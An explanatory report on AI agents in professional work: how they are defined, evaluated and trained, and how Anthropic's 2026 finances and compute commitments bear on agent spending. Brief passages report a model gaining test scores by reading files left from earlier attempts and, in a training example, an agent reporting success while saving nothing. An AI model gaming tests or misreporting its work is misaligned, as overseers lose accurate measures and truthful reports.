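# AI agents in professional work: where the investment goes, what the systems can do, and how far they may reach by 2028

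## What is an AI agent, and how is its work measured?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a system that reads and writes text, to work towards a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a company database, reads the result and chooses the next action. Software engineers were the first to use agents widely, and companies now also sell agents for customer service, sales, finance and insurance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train some of the most capable models, all offer their own agents.

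The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and note that the leading developers still define it differently. OpenAI emphasises independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises control, meaning that the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. Willison (2025) records the shortest definition, from Anthropic's Hannah Moran: "models using tools in a loop". This one is easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a system contains the loop, whereas independence comes in degrees.

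### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and carries out the actions it chooses. The harness passes the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with the name of a tool and how to use it. The harness then runs the tool and returns the result, such as a list of files or an error message, and the model either names another action or reports that it has finished. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* treats the returned result as crucial because it gives the model outside facts to check its progress against. Developers often also limit this loop with a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps, since an agent can get stuck repeating the same actions.

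A chatbot answers a message and leaves the person to carry out anything it recommends. In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in advance, and the model does its part at each step. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that will do the job, because agents cost more to run and an early mistake can affect all the later steps.

The Brazilian business magazine Exame offers an everyday example. Exame's *O que os agentes de IA revelam sobre o futuro do trabalho* (2026) contrasts a chatbot that suggests the wording of a payment reminder with an agent that looks up the overdue invoices, writes the reminders and logs them. Suppose an accounts clerk gives an agent that goal. The work might run like this:

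1. The agent searches the finance system for unpaid invoices past their due date and gets back 14.
2. It opens the latest bank statement, finds that two of the 14 customers paid yesterday, and takes them off the list.
3. It drafts 12 reminders, each with the invoice number, the amount and the due date.
4. It sends them. One bounces, so the agent looks for a newer address in the customer records and tries again.
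5. It logs each reminder, compares the log with the list, and stops.

After reading the error message, the agent chose to search for a newer address without being told to. A fixed workflow would have done this only if a programmer had foreseen the problem.

The clerk could step in at several points, but the obvious place for an approval is between drafting and sending. Searching for invoices changes nothing, and the clerk can correct a bad draft, but nobody can take back a wrong demand for payment once the customer has read it. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, with four arrangements. Under "human support", the agent recommends which customers to remind and the clerk does the rest. With a human "in the loop", the agent prepares each email but sends it only after the clerk approves. With a human "on the loop", it sends the emails unless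 the clerk stops it, and with the human "out of the loop", it works without human involvement. Commercial products mix these arrangements. Kiplinger describes agents that work within limits set by people, send an alert when they need approval, and keep a running log of each step.

### Capability, autonomy and coverage

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as separate from its skill. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A highly capable agent therefore has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background unwatched.

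Two systems in use at ExxonMobil show the gap between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system on a five-point scale for capability and another for permission. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its developers judged it capable of pursuing the whole goal unaided (level 4), but the company runs it under supervision (level 3) because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data systems. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once a crew has installed it in a well. The ratings are the company's own judgements, not test results. Still, they show that close supervision is poor evidence that an agent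 lacks ability, since the company may be supervising it because of the harm a mistake could do.

Coverage, a separate measure, is the share of a job that an agent's tasks make up. Sending reminders is one task of an accounts clerk, who may also settle disputes and agree payment plans. Exame's article describes a personnel coordinator who has an agent sort CVs by set criteria while the team keeps the hiring decision. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers by Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert labour. They estimated that core professional activities took up 47% of their time, with the rest going on learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. The respondents all came from one company's pool, and agents can do some administration too. But a test of core tasks alone leaves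 out about half of the working week, so a score of 90% on it would not mean that an agent could do 90% of the job.

### Tests with a grader

Evidence about agents comes from tests, blind comparisons with professionals, logs of real use, and results in firms or the wider economy. In a test, researchers fix a task and its success criteria in advance, let the agent attempt it in an isolated copy of a workplace, and score the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

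When an outcome has one correct form, a program can check it easily and consistently, but such checks can be too strict. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses 516 business-support tasks in which a run passes only if the final records match the expected ones. An agent that makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form therefore fails.

A legal memo has no single correct form, and for work of that kind experts write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Vidgen and colleagues used about four criteria per task and included only essentials. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, averages 150 per task and weights them from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"). A rubric for the invoice task might look like this, with weights on the same scale:

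| Criterion | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every overdue invoice | Met | 10 |
| Each reminder gives the right amount and date | Met | 5 |
| No reminder goes to a customer who has paid | Not met | 10 |
| The log has an entry for every reminder | Met | 3 |

The agent met three of the four criteria, so its average criteria score is 75%. Weighted by importance, it scores 18 out of 28, or 64%. It fails under all-or-nothing grading, which is usually reported as pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without retries. If an agent finished 100 tasks with this same result, its average criteria score would be 75% and its pass@1 would be zero. Both figures are correct. Work that is three-quarters right can still help a clerk who checks every draft, but without that check, this draft would demand money from a customer who had already paid.

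An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The 98% figure is more relevant to someone who can pick the best of three drafts, and the 42% figure to a customer who needs the right answer every time.

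Grading at this scale takes more hours than experts have, so a language model often applies the rubric. Vidgen and colleagues compared their AI judge with 747 expert verdicts on single criteria, and it agreed with 98.5% of them. Agreement is easier to reach on short factual criteria than on overall quality.

Tests with a grader let researchers compare agents on the same tasks before release and rerun those tasks after every change to the model or the harness. They are also used to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. But a score depends on the harness and the grader as well as the model. Anthropic reports that one model's score on a test more than doubled after a researcher fixed errors in the set-up and used a less restrictive harness. One of the errors was a grader that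 rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Errors can also inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model gained an advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore reads transcripts as well as counting passes, though this cannot fix a test whose tasks differ from the work people actually do.

### Blind comparison with professionals

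Another way to judge a memo or slide deck is to compare it with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, did this with tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation saw the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's. With 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses, the rate is 50%.

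This captures qualities that a checklist misses, such as structure, style and relevance. But the measure is relative, so a losing report counts as one loss whether it is still usable or contains an error that would ruin a deal. Taste also affects the results, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect too, because OpenAI's models favoured long dashes and Grok, made by xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name. Some researchers save money by replacing the experts with an AI judge. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), that judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, but the sample is too small to show whether the substitution is safe.

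The larger limit is that Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context into each request and allowed only one delivery, with no chance to question a client or consult a colleague. In an office, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

### Logs of real use

Developers can also study how people use agents, which tests of ability do not measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%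 for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in.

Logs record what people delegate, which may be less than the agent could do. The median turn in Claude Code, from the moment the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. That figure isn't comparable to a time horizon in hours, because it measures the agent's running time, with people interrupting and changing their minds, while a time horizon measures how long a person would need for the task.

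The data has other limits. It covers only Anthropic's own customers. For agents that those customers build themselves, the company analysed single actions and could not always tell a real financial trade from a simulated one. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but this additional data still comes from one product. Session logs also do not show whether the finished work was any good or whether someone later redid it.

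### Results in firms and the economy

Employers want to know whether agents get invoices paid sooner or let the same staff handle more customers. Company figures on time, cost and revenue can show this, and they include the hours people spend checking and correcting the agent's work, which test scores leave out. But the figures rarely isolate the agent's effect, because a firm that brings in agents may also reorganise a department and change its prices in the same year. The cleanest way to isolate it is to give the agent to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. Anthropic's guide to evaluation recommends such trials for measuring real outcomes, but notes that they take days or weeks and give little information about why a result changed.

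National figures on employment and output include people who never use an agent, and they are slow to reflect new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues point to electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. Flat productivity therefore does not show that agents cannot do the work. Many firms are not yet collecting the figures that would help. In a 2026 survey by Zappts, cited by Exame, 55.1% of the large Brazilian companies questioned had no structured way of tracking the return on their AI spending.

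## Where does the money for frontier AI go, and how much of it is for agents?

Most of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train AI models and run them for customers. The share of compute used for agents is harder to establish, because the same chips also train and run chatbots. The clearest evidence on both questions comes from Anthropic, which published detailed accounts in October 2026 before selling shares on the stock market. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but only confidentially.

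### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic sells access to Claude, its family of models, mostly to businesses that use it to write software and handle office work. On 26 October it filed a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US market regulator. The table combines figures from the filing or an earlier draft of it, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, by Financial Express, and by Observer in *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

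| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.2 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.3 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 200% | 160% | 55% |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Net loss | 13.0 | 42.0 | 80.7 |

The operating loss is the shortfall from running the business. In 2025 it included $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. The net loss also includes changes in the value of financial instruments, which make a large difference here.

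Anthropic spent far more on compute than it received in revenue in 2025, but just over half of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Timing explains part of the change, because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and had largely settled its compute bill before it knew how much customers would buy. When demand jumped, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the improvement reflects scarcity as well as efficiency.

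Anthropic's booked compute capacity ran short in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* gives two causes. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, and it booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay and donations, still fell from 19% to 11%, so the more expensive compute did reduce profitability.

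Serving customers accounts for the smaller part of Anthropic's compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that it took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of 2026, and that free access to Claude took at most another $0.6 billion. That leaves at least $5.9 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and Claude's use inside the company. Revenue more than covered the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar after that cost, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

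The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to spending, because $72.4 billion of it came mainly from a rise in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and may swap the loan for shares worth $100. If the shares triple in price, the note is worth $300, and the company must book the extra $200 as a loss even though it has paid nobody. This loss grew as Anthropic became more valuable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports the same charge as $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting this charge and the operating loss from the net loss leaves about $7.7 billion, which also came from outside the company's operations.

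Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. So Anthropic had not yet spent most of its investors' money, which is there to meet large future bills.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

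Press reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at between $441 billion and nearly $900 billion. The totals differ because they cover different contracts at different dates, and some include money that Anthropic may never owe. The table compares the contracts that CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports from a September draft of the prospectus with those that Tom's Hardware lists from the October filing.

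| Supplier | September draft ($bn) | October filing ($bn) | Must Anthropic pay for capacity it doesn't use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 | Yes |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | Yes |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | Yes |
| SpaceX's AI unit | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | No, it can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | – | up to 44.6 | Yes, once Nscale delivers |
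| Lambda | – | 41.3 | Yes, if Lambda secures its site in time |
| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | No fixed sum |
| Further Google-designed chips, 2028–2031 | – | 125–150 | Not stated |
| Total | about 518 | about 782–807 | |

The September column adds up to $518 billion, the figure in CNA's headline. The first four rows total $414 billion, or 80%, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

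The lowest figure, $441 billion, comes from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. He added up seven contracts in the October filing, reached $630 billion, and counted only the 70% that Anthropic cannot cancel. The first seven rows of the October column give a similar total, $637 billion. A middle figure of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of earlier agreements with the chips reserved for 2028 to 2031. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* attributes this figure to Fortune. The figure of roughly $800 billion is the sum of every row. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating that sum as a fixed liability, since it mixes firm obligations with spending that may not happen.

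Anthropic left its total blank in October, then reported $895.4 billion of purchases and leases in an amended filing on 2 November. This is more than the sum of the table, even though it excludes AMD and the later Google chips because those deals have no fixed price. Without them, the contracts in the table come to about $640 billion, so some $250 billion must come from elsewhere. Long data-centre leases could account for much of it, since the payments run to 2045 and the last contract in the table ends in 2036. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites one such lease, for about 401 megawatts over 20 years at a site in Kentucky.

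Anthropic's own figure is the best guide to the total it has committed to pay, but the payments are spread over almost two decades. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is more useful for judging the near term. That is about three times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its second-quarter pace, and roughly equal to a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay the first year's amount even if sales stopped growing. After that, it would need either much higher revenue or more outside money.

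The contract terms determine who bears the loss if customers don't come. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion under the Amazon agreement by April 2036, and must pay Amazon the difference if it uses less capacity. Under the SpaceX agreement, Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered the full capacity, but after the first few months it can cancel with three months' notice. In a slump, Anthropic could therefore end its largest monthly bill fairly quickly, but it would still owe most of its other commitments.

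Commitments to spend on computing have grown very fast. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments at $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's Stargate project is a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, though OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

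### Who builds and finances the data centres

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI means mainly data centres and chips. Anthropic's own capital expenditure was $482 million in the first half of 2026, which is small relative to its commitments. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google have so far built most of the capacity and rented it out. Adding Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers' capital expenditure therefore counts some chips twice, first when Amazon buys them and again when Anthropic pays Amazon to use them.

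This arrangement is starting to change. Anthropic now leases some chips directly, buys others, and puts them in data centres that other companies run for it. In one deal, announced on the day of the October filing, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will lend to a new company, which will use the $63 billion to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom makes up the gap between the equipment's resale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if Anthropic owed $10 billion when it defaulted and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion, leaving $2.75 billion uncovered.

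The guarantee makes the loan safer for the banks by moving the risk to Broadcom, whose liability could reach about $43 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports a warning from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, that such guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A credit-rating official says fewer companies can use Google's specialised chips than Nvidia's, so a lender that needed a new tenant for them would have more trouble finding one.

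Anthropic's suppliers also finance it in other ways. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at 9% interest, or 13% if its revenue doesn't meet agreed conditions. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, can invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion as new capacity comes into use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, and together they brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Investors call this circular financing, because a supplier's money can come back to it as orders for its own products. That makes it harder to tell how much of the demand comes from people who want to use AI. But most of Anthropic's sales through those resellers go to outside businesses, and its revenue growth is hard to explain by supplier money alone.

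### The flotation and investors' doubts about debt

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, or $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares to other companies. The private buyers included Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia, which all supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million of the publicly offered shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so roughly $1.9 billion of the proceeds went to them and not to the company.

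Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Reports that the company was worth $2 trillion use the opening price and include shares promised to employees but not yet owned by them. At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only the shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion with the promised ones.

Investors had expected a higher valuation a few weeks earlier. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers' estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, some buyers were talking about $1.1 trillion. Analysts also disagreed after the listing. Morningstar estimated fair value at $92 a share, while Melius Research set a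 two-year target of $155.

The doubts extend to the whole industry. When Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) attributes the scepticism to worries that returns may never justify the spending on data centres and the debt behind it. Companies have still kept raising money. Meta set out to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that he hopes the company will one day have a credit rating good enough to borrow cheaply.

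A contract that obliges Anthropic to pay for unused capacity exposes investors to much the same risk as a loan, because the payments stay fixed when sales fall. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to make a profit for a quarter or two and then return to losses. His argument depends on new capacity arriving faster than customers. In the third quarter, however, customers arrived faster than capacity, and Anthropic paid extra to serve them. The evidence so far comes from a shortage of compute, so it doesn't show what would happen in a glut. Brad Gerstner, an early investor in Anthropic, recommends its shares as a way to invest in AI applications, while his firm has cut its holdings in AI infrastructure.

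### How much of the money is for agents

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much it spends on agents. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute between training, research and customers, or between agents and chatbots. Indirect signs suggest that agents drive a good deal of the growth in paid use, but they aren't enough to estimate agents' share of the budget.

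Even full access to Anthropic's books wouldn't settle how much it spends on agents, because the same model serves as both agent and chatbot. Practice on simulated office tasks, for example, may make a model a better agent and also improve its answers in a chat. If, purely for illustration, agents use 60% of the compute that serves paying customers, that use would have cost Anthropic $1.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 16% of its compute bill. But agents also depend on training and research, and assigning them 60% of those costs as well raises their total to $5.0 billion, or 56% of the bill. The difference comes entirely from the rule for dividing shared costs. Someone who thinks Anthropic would train the same models anyway should prefer the lower figure, while someone who thinks it trains them mainly to build agents could defend a figure higher than either.

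#### Revenue

How customers pay is one clue to how much of the money is for agents. Reuters reports that in 2025 about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by usage, and $789 million from subscriptions. An agent can make dozens of requests to the model for a single task, so a business that relies on agents will run up a large bill. But a company that has Claude sort a million emails, with one request for each, also pays by usage, and it isn't using an agent. Subscription revenue can also include money for agents, since subscribers can run Claude Code under a fixed monthly plan.

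Claude Code's own revenue is more direct evidence. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the product's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) had passed $1 billion about six months after its release, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. The company's total revenue in the second half of 2025 was about $3.4 billion, or $6.8 billion annualized, which would make Claude Code about a seventh of it. The true share was probably a little lower, because total revenue was rising quickly and would have been above that average by December. But the figure excludes agents that customers built for themselves on Claude. It is also a year old, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has multiplied since.

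Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) cites Anthropic's finding that three-quarters of the companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", meaning they handed over whole tasks such as writing a report or a program. This suggests that businesses were buying finished work more often than advice. But the figure counts companies rather than spending, so a firm that spends $1,000 counts as much as one that spends $10 million. Delegating a whole task also doesn't always involve an agent, since a model can write a whole report in a single reply.

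OpenAI's revenue is even less informative about spending on agents. One source told Reuters that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at $50 billion in talks with investors in October, and said that growth had accelerated after the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model. A new model can attract both people who chat with it and businesses that build agents on it, and the total doesn't separate the revenue from each group.

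#### Internal use

Anthropic is also a heavy user of its own agents. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the value of this use first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay. This value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Much of this use is agent work. Employees use Claude to run experiments, prepare training data, test models for safety and write code, and some direct several agents at once.

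The comparison with staff costs needs care because Anthropic values its own use at the prices it charges customers. It keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, so use worth $100 million at those prices might cost only around $15 million to provide. But a company short of compute may have to turn away a paying customer to run an internal agent, and then the lost sale is the better measure. The real cost lies between the two, depending on how tight capacity is. Internal use also includes employees just asking Claude questions, and Anthropic has not published what share of the total that makes up.

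#### Products, acquisitions and funding

Anthropic's choice of products suggests a focus on agents. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's steady stream of business customers to its early focus on training models for programming. Anthropic has since added Claude Cowork, an agent for businesses, to its chatbot and its coding agent, Claude Code. In December 2025 it bought Bun, whose software runs JavaScript programs, to make Claude Code faster and cheaper to run. The price is undisclosed, but an acquisition like this is easier to count as spending on agents than a data centre is, because it has a stated purpose and improves one product.

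The larger funding rounds have broader purposes. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, it said it would spend the money on safety research, more compute, and expanding its products and partnerships. In an announcement by GIC, the Singaporean state fund that co-led the round, Anthropic's finance chief named Claude Code and Cowork as tools the company was working to improve. That comment shows where management wanted investors to look for growth, but it doesn't commit a specific part of the $65 billion to either product. Some of the money came from companies with their own interest in compute. Anthropic lists $15 billion from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, and names the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as partners in the round.

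Venture capital for companies that sell only agents should be simpler to classify. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation, according to a headline in *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation*. All of that is money for agents in the sense that it went into an agent business. It is small beside Anthropic's $65 billion, and adding the two could mislead, because when an agent company pays a frontier developer to use its models, the same dollars appear first as venture funding and then as the developer's revenue.

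#### Research aims

Anthropic's research plans may eventually matter more for spending than its current products do. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", by which he means AI systems that build better AI systems, as the core of the business plan in the prospectus. He notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic states that the compute it uses internally speeds up its development of later models. If the company acts on that belief, it has a reason to give agents more compute even when it could sell that compute to customers.

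A rise in that spending would be hard to see from outside. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test ten ways of training a model. The agent's reasoning uses some compute, and the ten training runs it starts may use far more. If the researcher had started those runs by hand, they would count as ordinary research. As agents run more experiments, more of the same research budget could look like spending on agents, even if total compute stays the same.

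## How are models trained for multi-step work?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. It can learn a lot about spreadsheets this way, but it gets no practice using them. Developers provide that practice through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that this method made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

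### From eight attempts to one update

Agents practise in a training environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. The task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales data. The model opens files and edits cells in the copy, and a program compares the model's table with a correct one.

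Suppose the model attempts this task eight times from the same starting file. It chooses its words and actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. The grader gives 1 for a correct table and 0 for anything else.

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left out a region | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Correct table | 1 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Counted refunds as sales | 0 | −0.25 |
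| 4 | Ran out of steps | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | Correct table | 1 | +0.75 |
| 6 | Counted one month twice | 0 | −0.25 |
| 7 | Used last year's file | 0 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Reported success but saved nothing | 0 | −0.25 |

The average reward is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. An update then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its choices in attempts 2 and 5 become slightly more likely and its choices in the other six slightly less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. Its standard form also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards, which turns +0.75 into about +1.73 and −0.25 into about −0.58. Developers repeat the process over many tasks, and the small changes add up.

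In the basic method, every step of an attempt gets the same credit. If the model wasted ten steps in attempt 5 before getting the table right, the update makes those steps more likely too. Useless steps turn up in failures as well as successes, so their effect tends to cancel out eventually, but this takes a lot of attempts when tasks are long.

The model also learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts get the same score, because every difference from the average is then zero. Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, the chance of at least one success is 15% in eight attempts and 73% in 64. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may drop the task for harder ones.

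Developers can also train a model to copy a single good example. This is simpler because it needs neither a reliable grader nor a mix of successes and failures, but someone has to produce the example first. With reinforcement learning, the model can find a method that nobody showed it, as long as the grader scores good results correctly.

### What developers buy

Developers buy simulated copies of office software to train agents. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists Slack, Salesforce and Gmail among the products that companies copy, and describes tasks that combine several of these copies. An agent might be writing code when a message arrives in the simulated Slack asking for a change. According to Barber and Denain, a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product like Slack around $300,000. One researcher at an AI developer complained that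 many copies are too buggy to be useful.

Each copy needs tasks, which mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 apiece, or occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. The computing time to train on a task can cost more than the task itself, at about $2,400 by the estimate of Mechanize, a company that builds environments. A developer that bought a $300,000 copy of Slack and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would pay $600,000 for the environment and tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate another $720,000 for computing. A cheap task is therefore a poor saving if its grader is faulty, because the developer still pays about $2,400 to train on it.

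Professionals write many of the tasks and the rubrics for grading them. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint, for which the seller might hire management consultants and designers to define a good slide deck. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions drawn from cases she has seen, grades the answers against a rubric that she and other doctors agreed on, and steps in when an answer is misleading or unsafe. The most sought-after experts earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

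Records of real work are also for sale. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) gives Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of what one user did in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a work scenario with every operation included. Buyers there have become stricter. They now train models with and without a batch of data to see whether it helps, and stop buying from sellers whose data proves to be poor.

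### How much they spend, and with whom

No reliable total exists for spending on training environments. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that in September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. The amount discussed is small compared with what Anthropic spends on computing. Gold cites a PitchBook analyst who values the wider industry of experts training AI at $17 billion or more, but it isn't clear whether this figure means yearly sales.

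The sellers' own figures are more concrete. The table draws on NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) and Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Barber and Denain also list Turing among the established data companies that now sell environments.

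| Company | Sales | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion gross run rate, November 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion revenue in 2024 | About $24 billion (Forbes estimate) |
| Scale AI | – | About $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million run rate, September 2026 | $3.5 billion, September 2026 |

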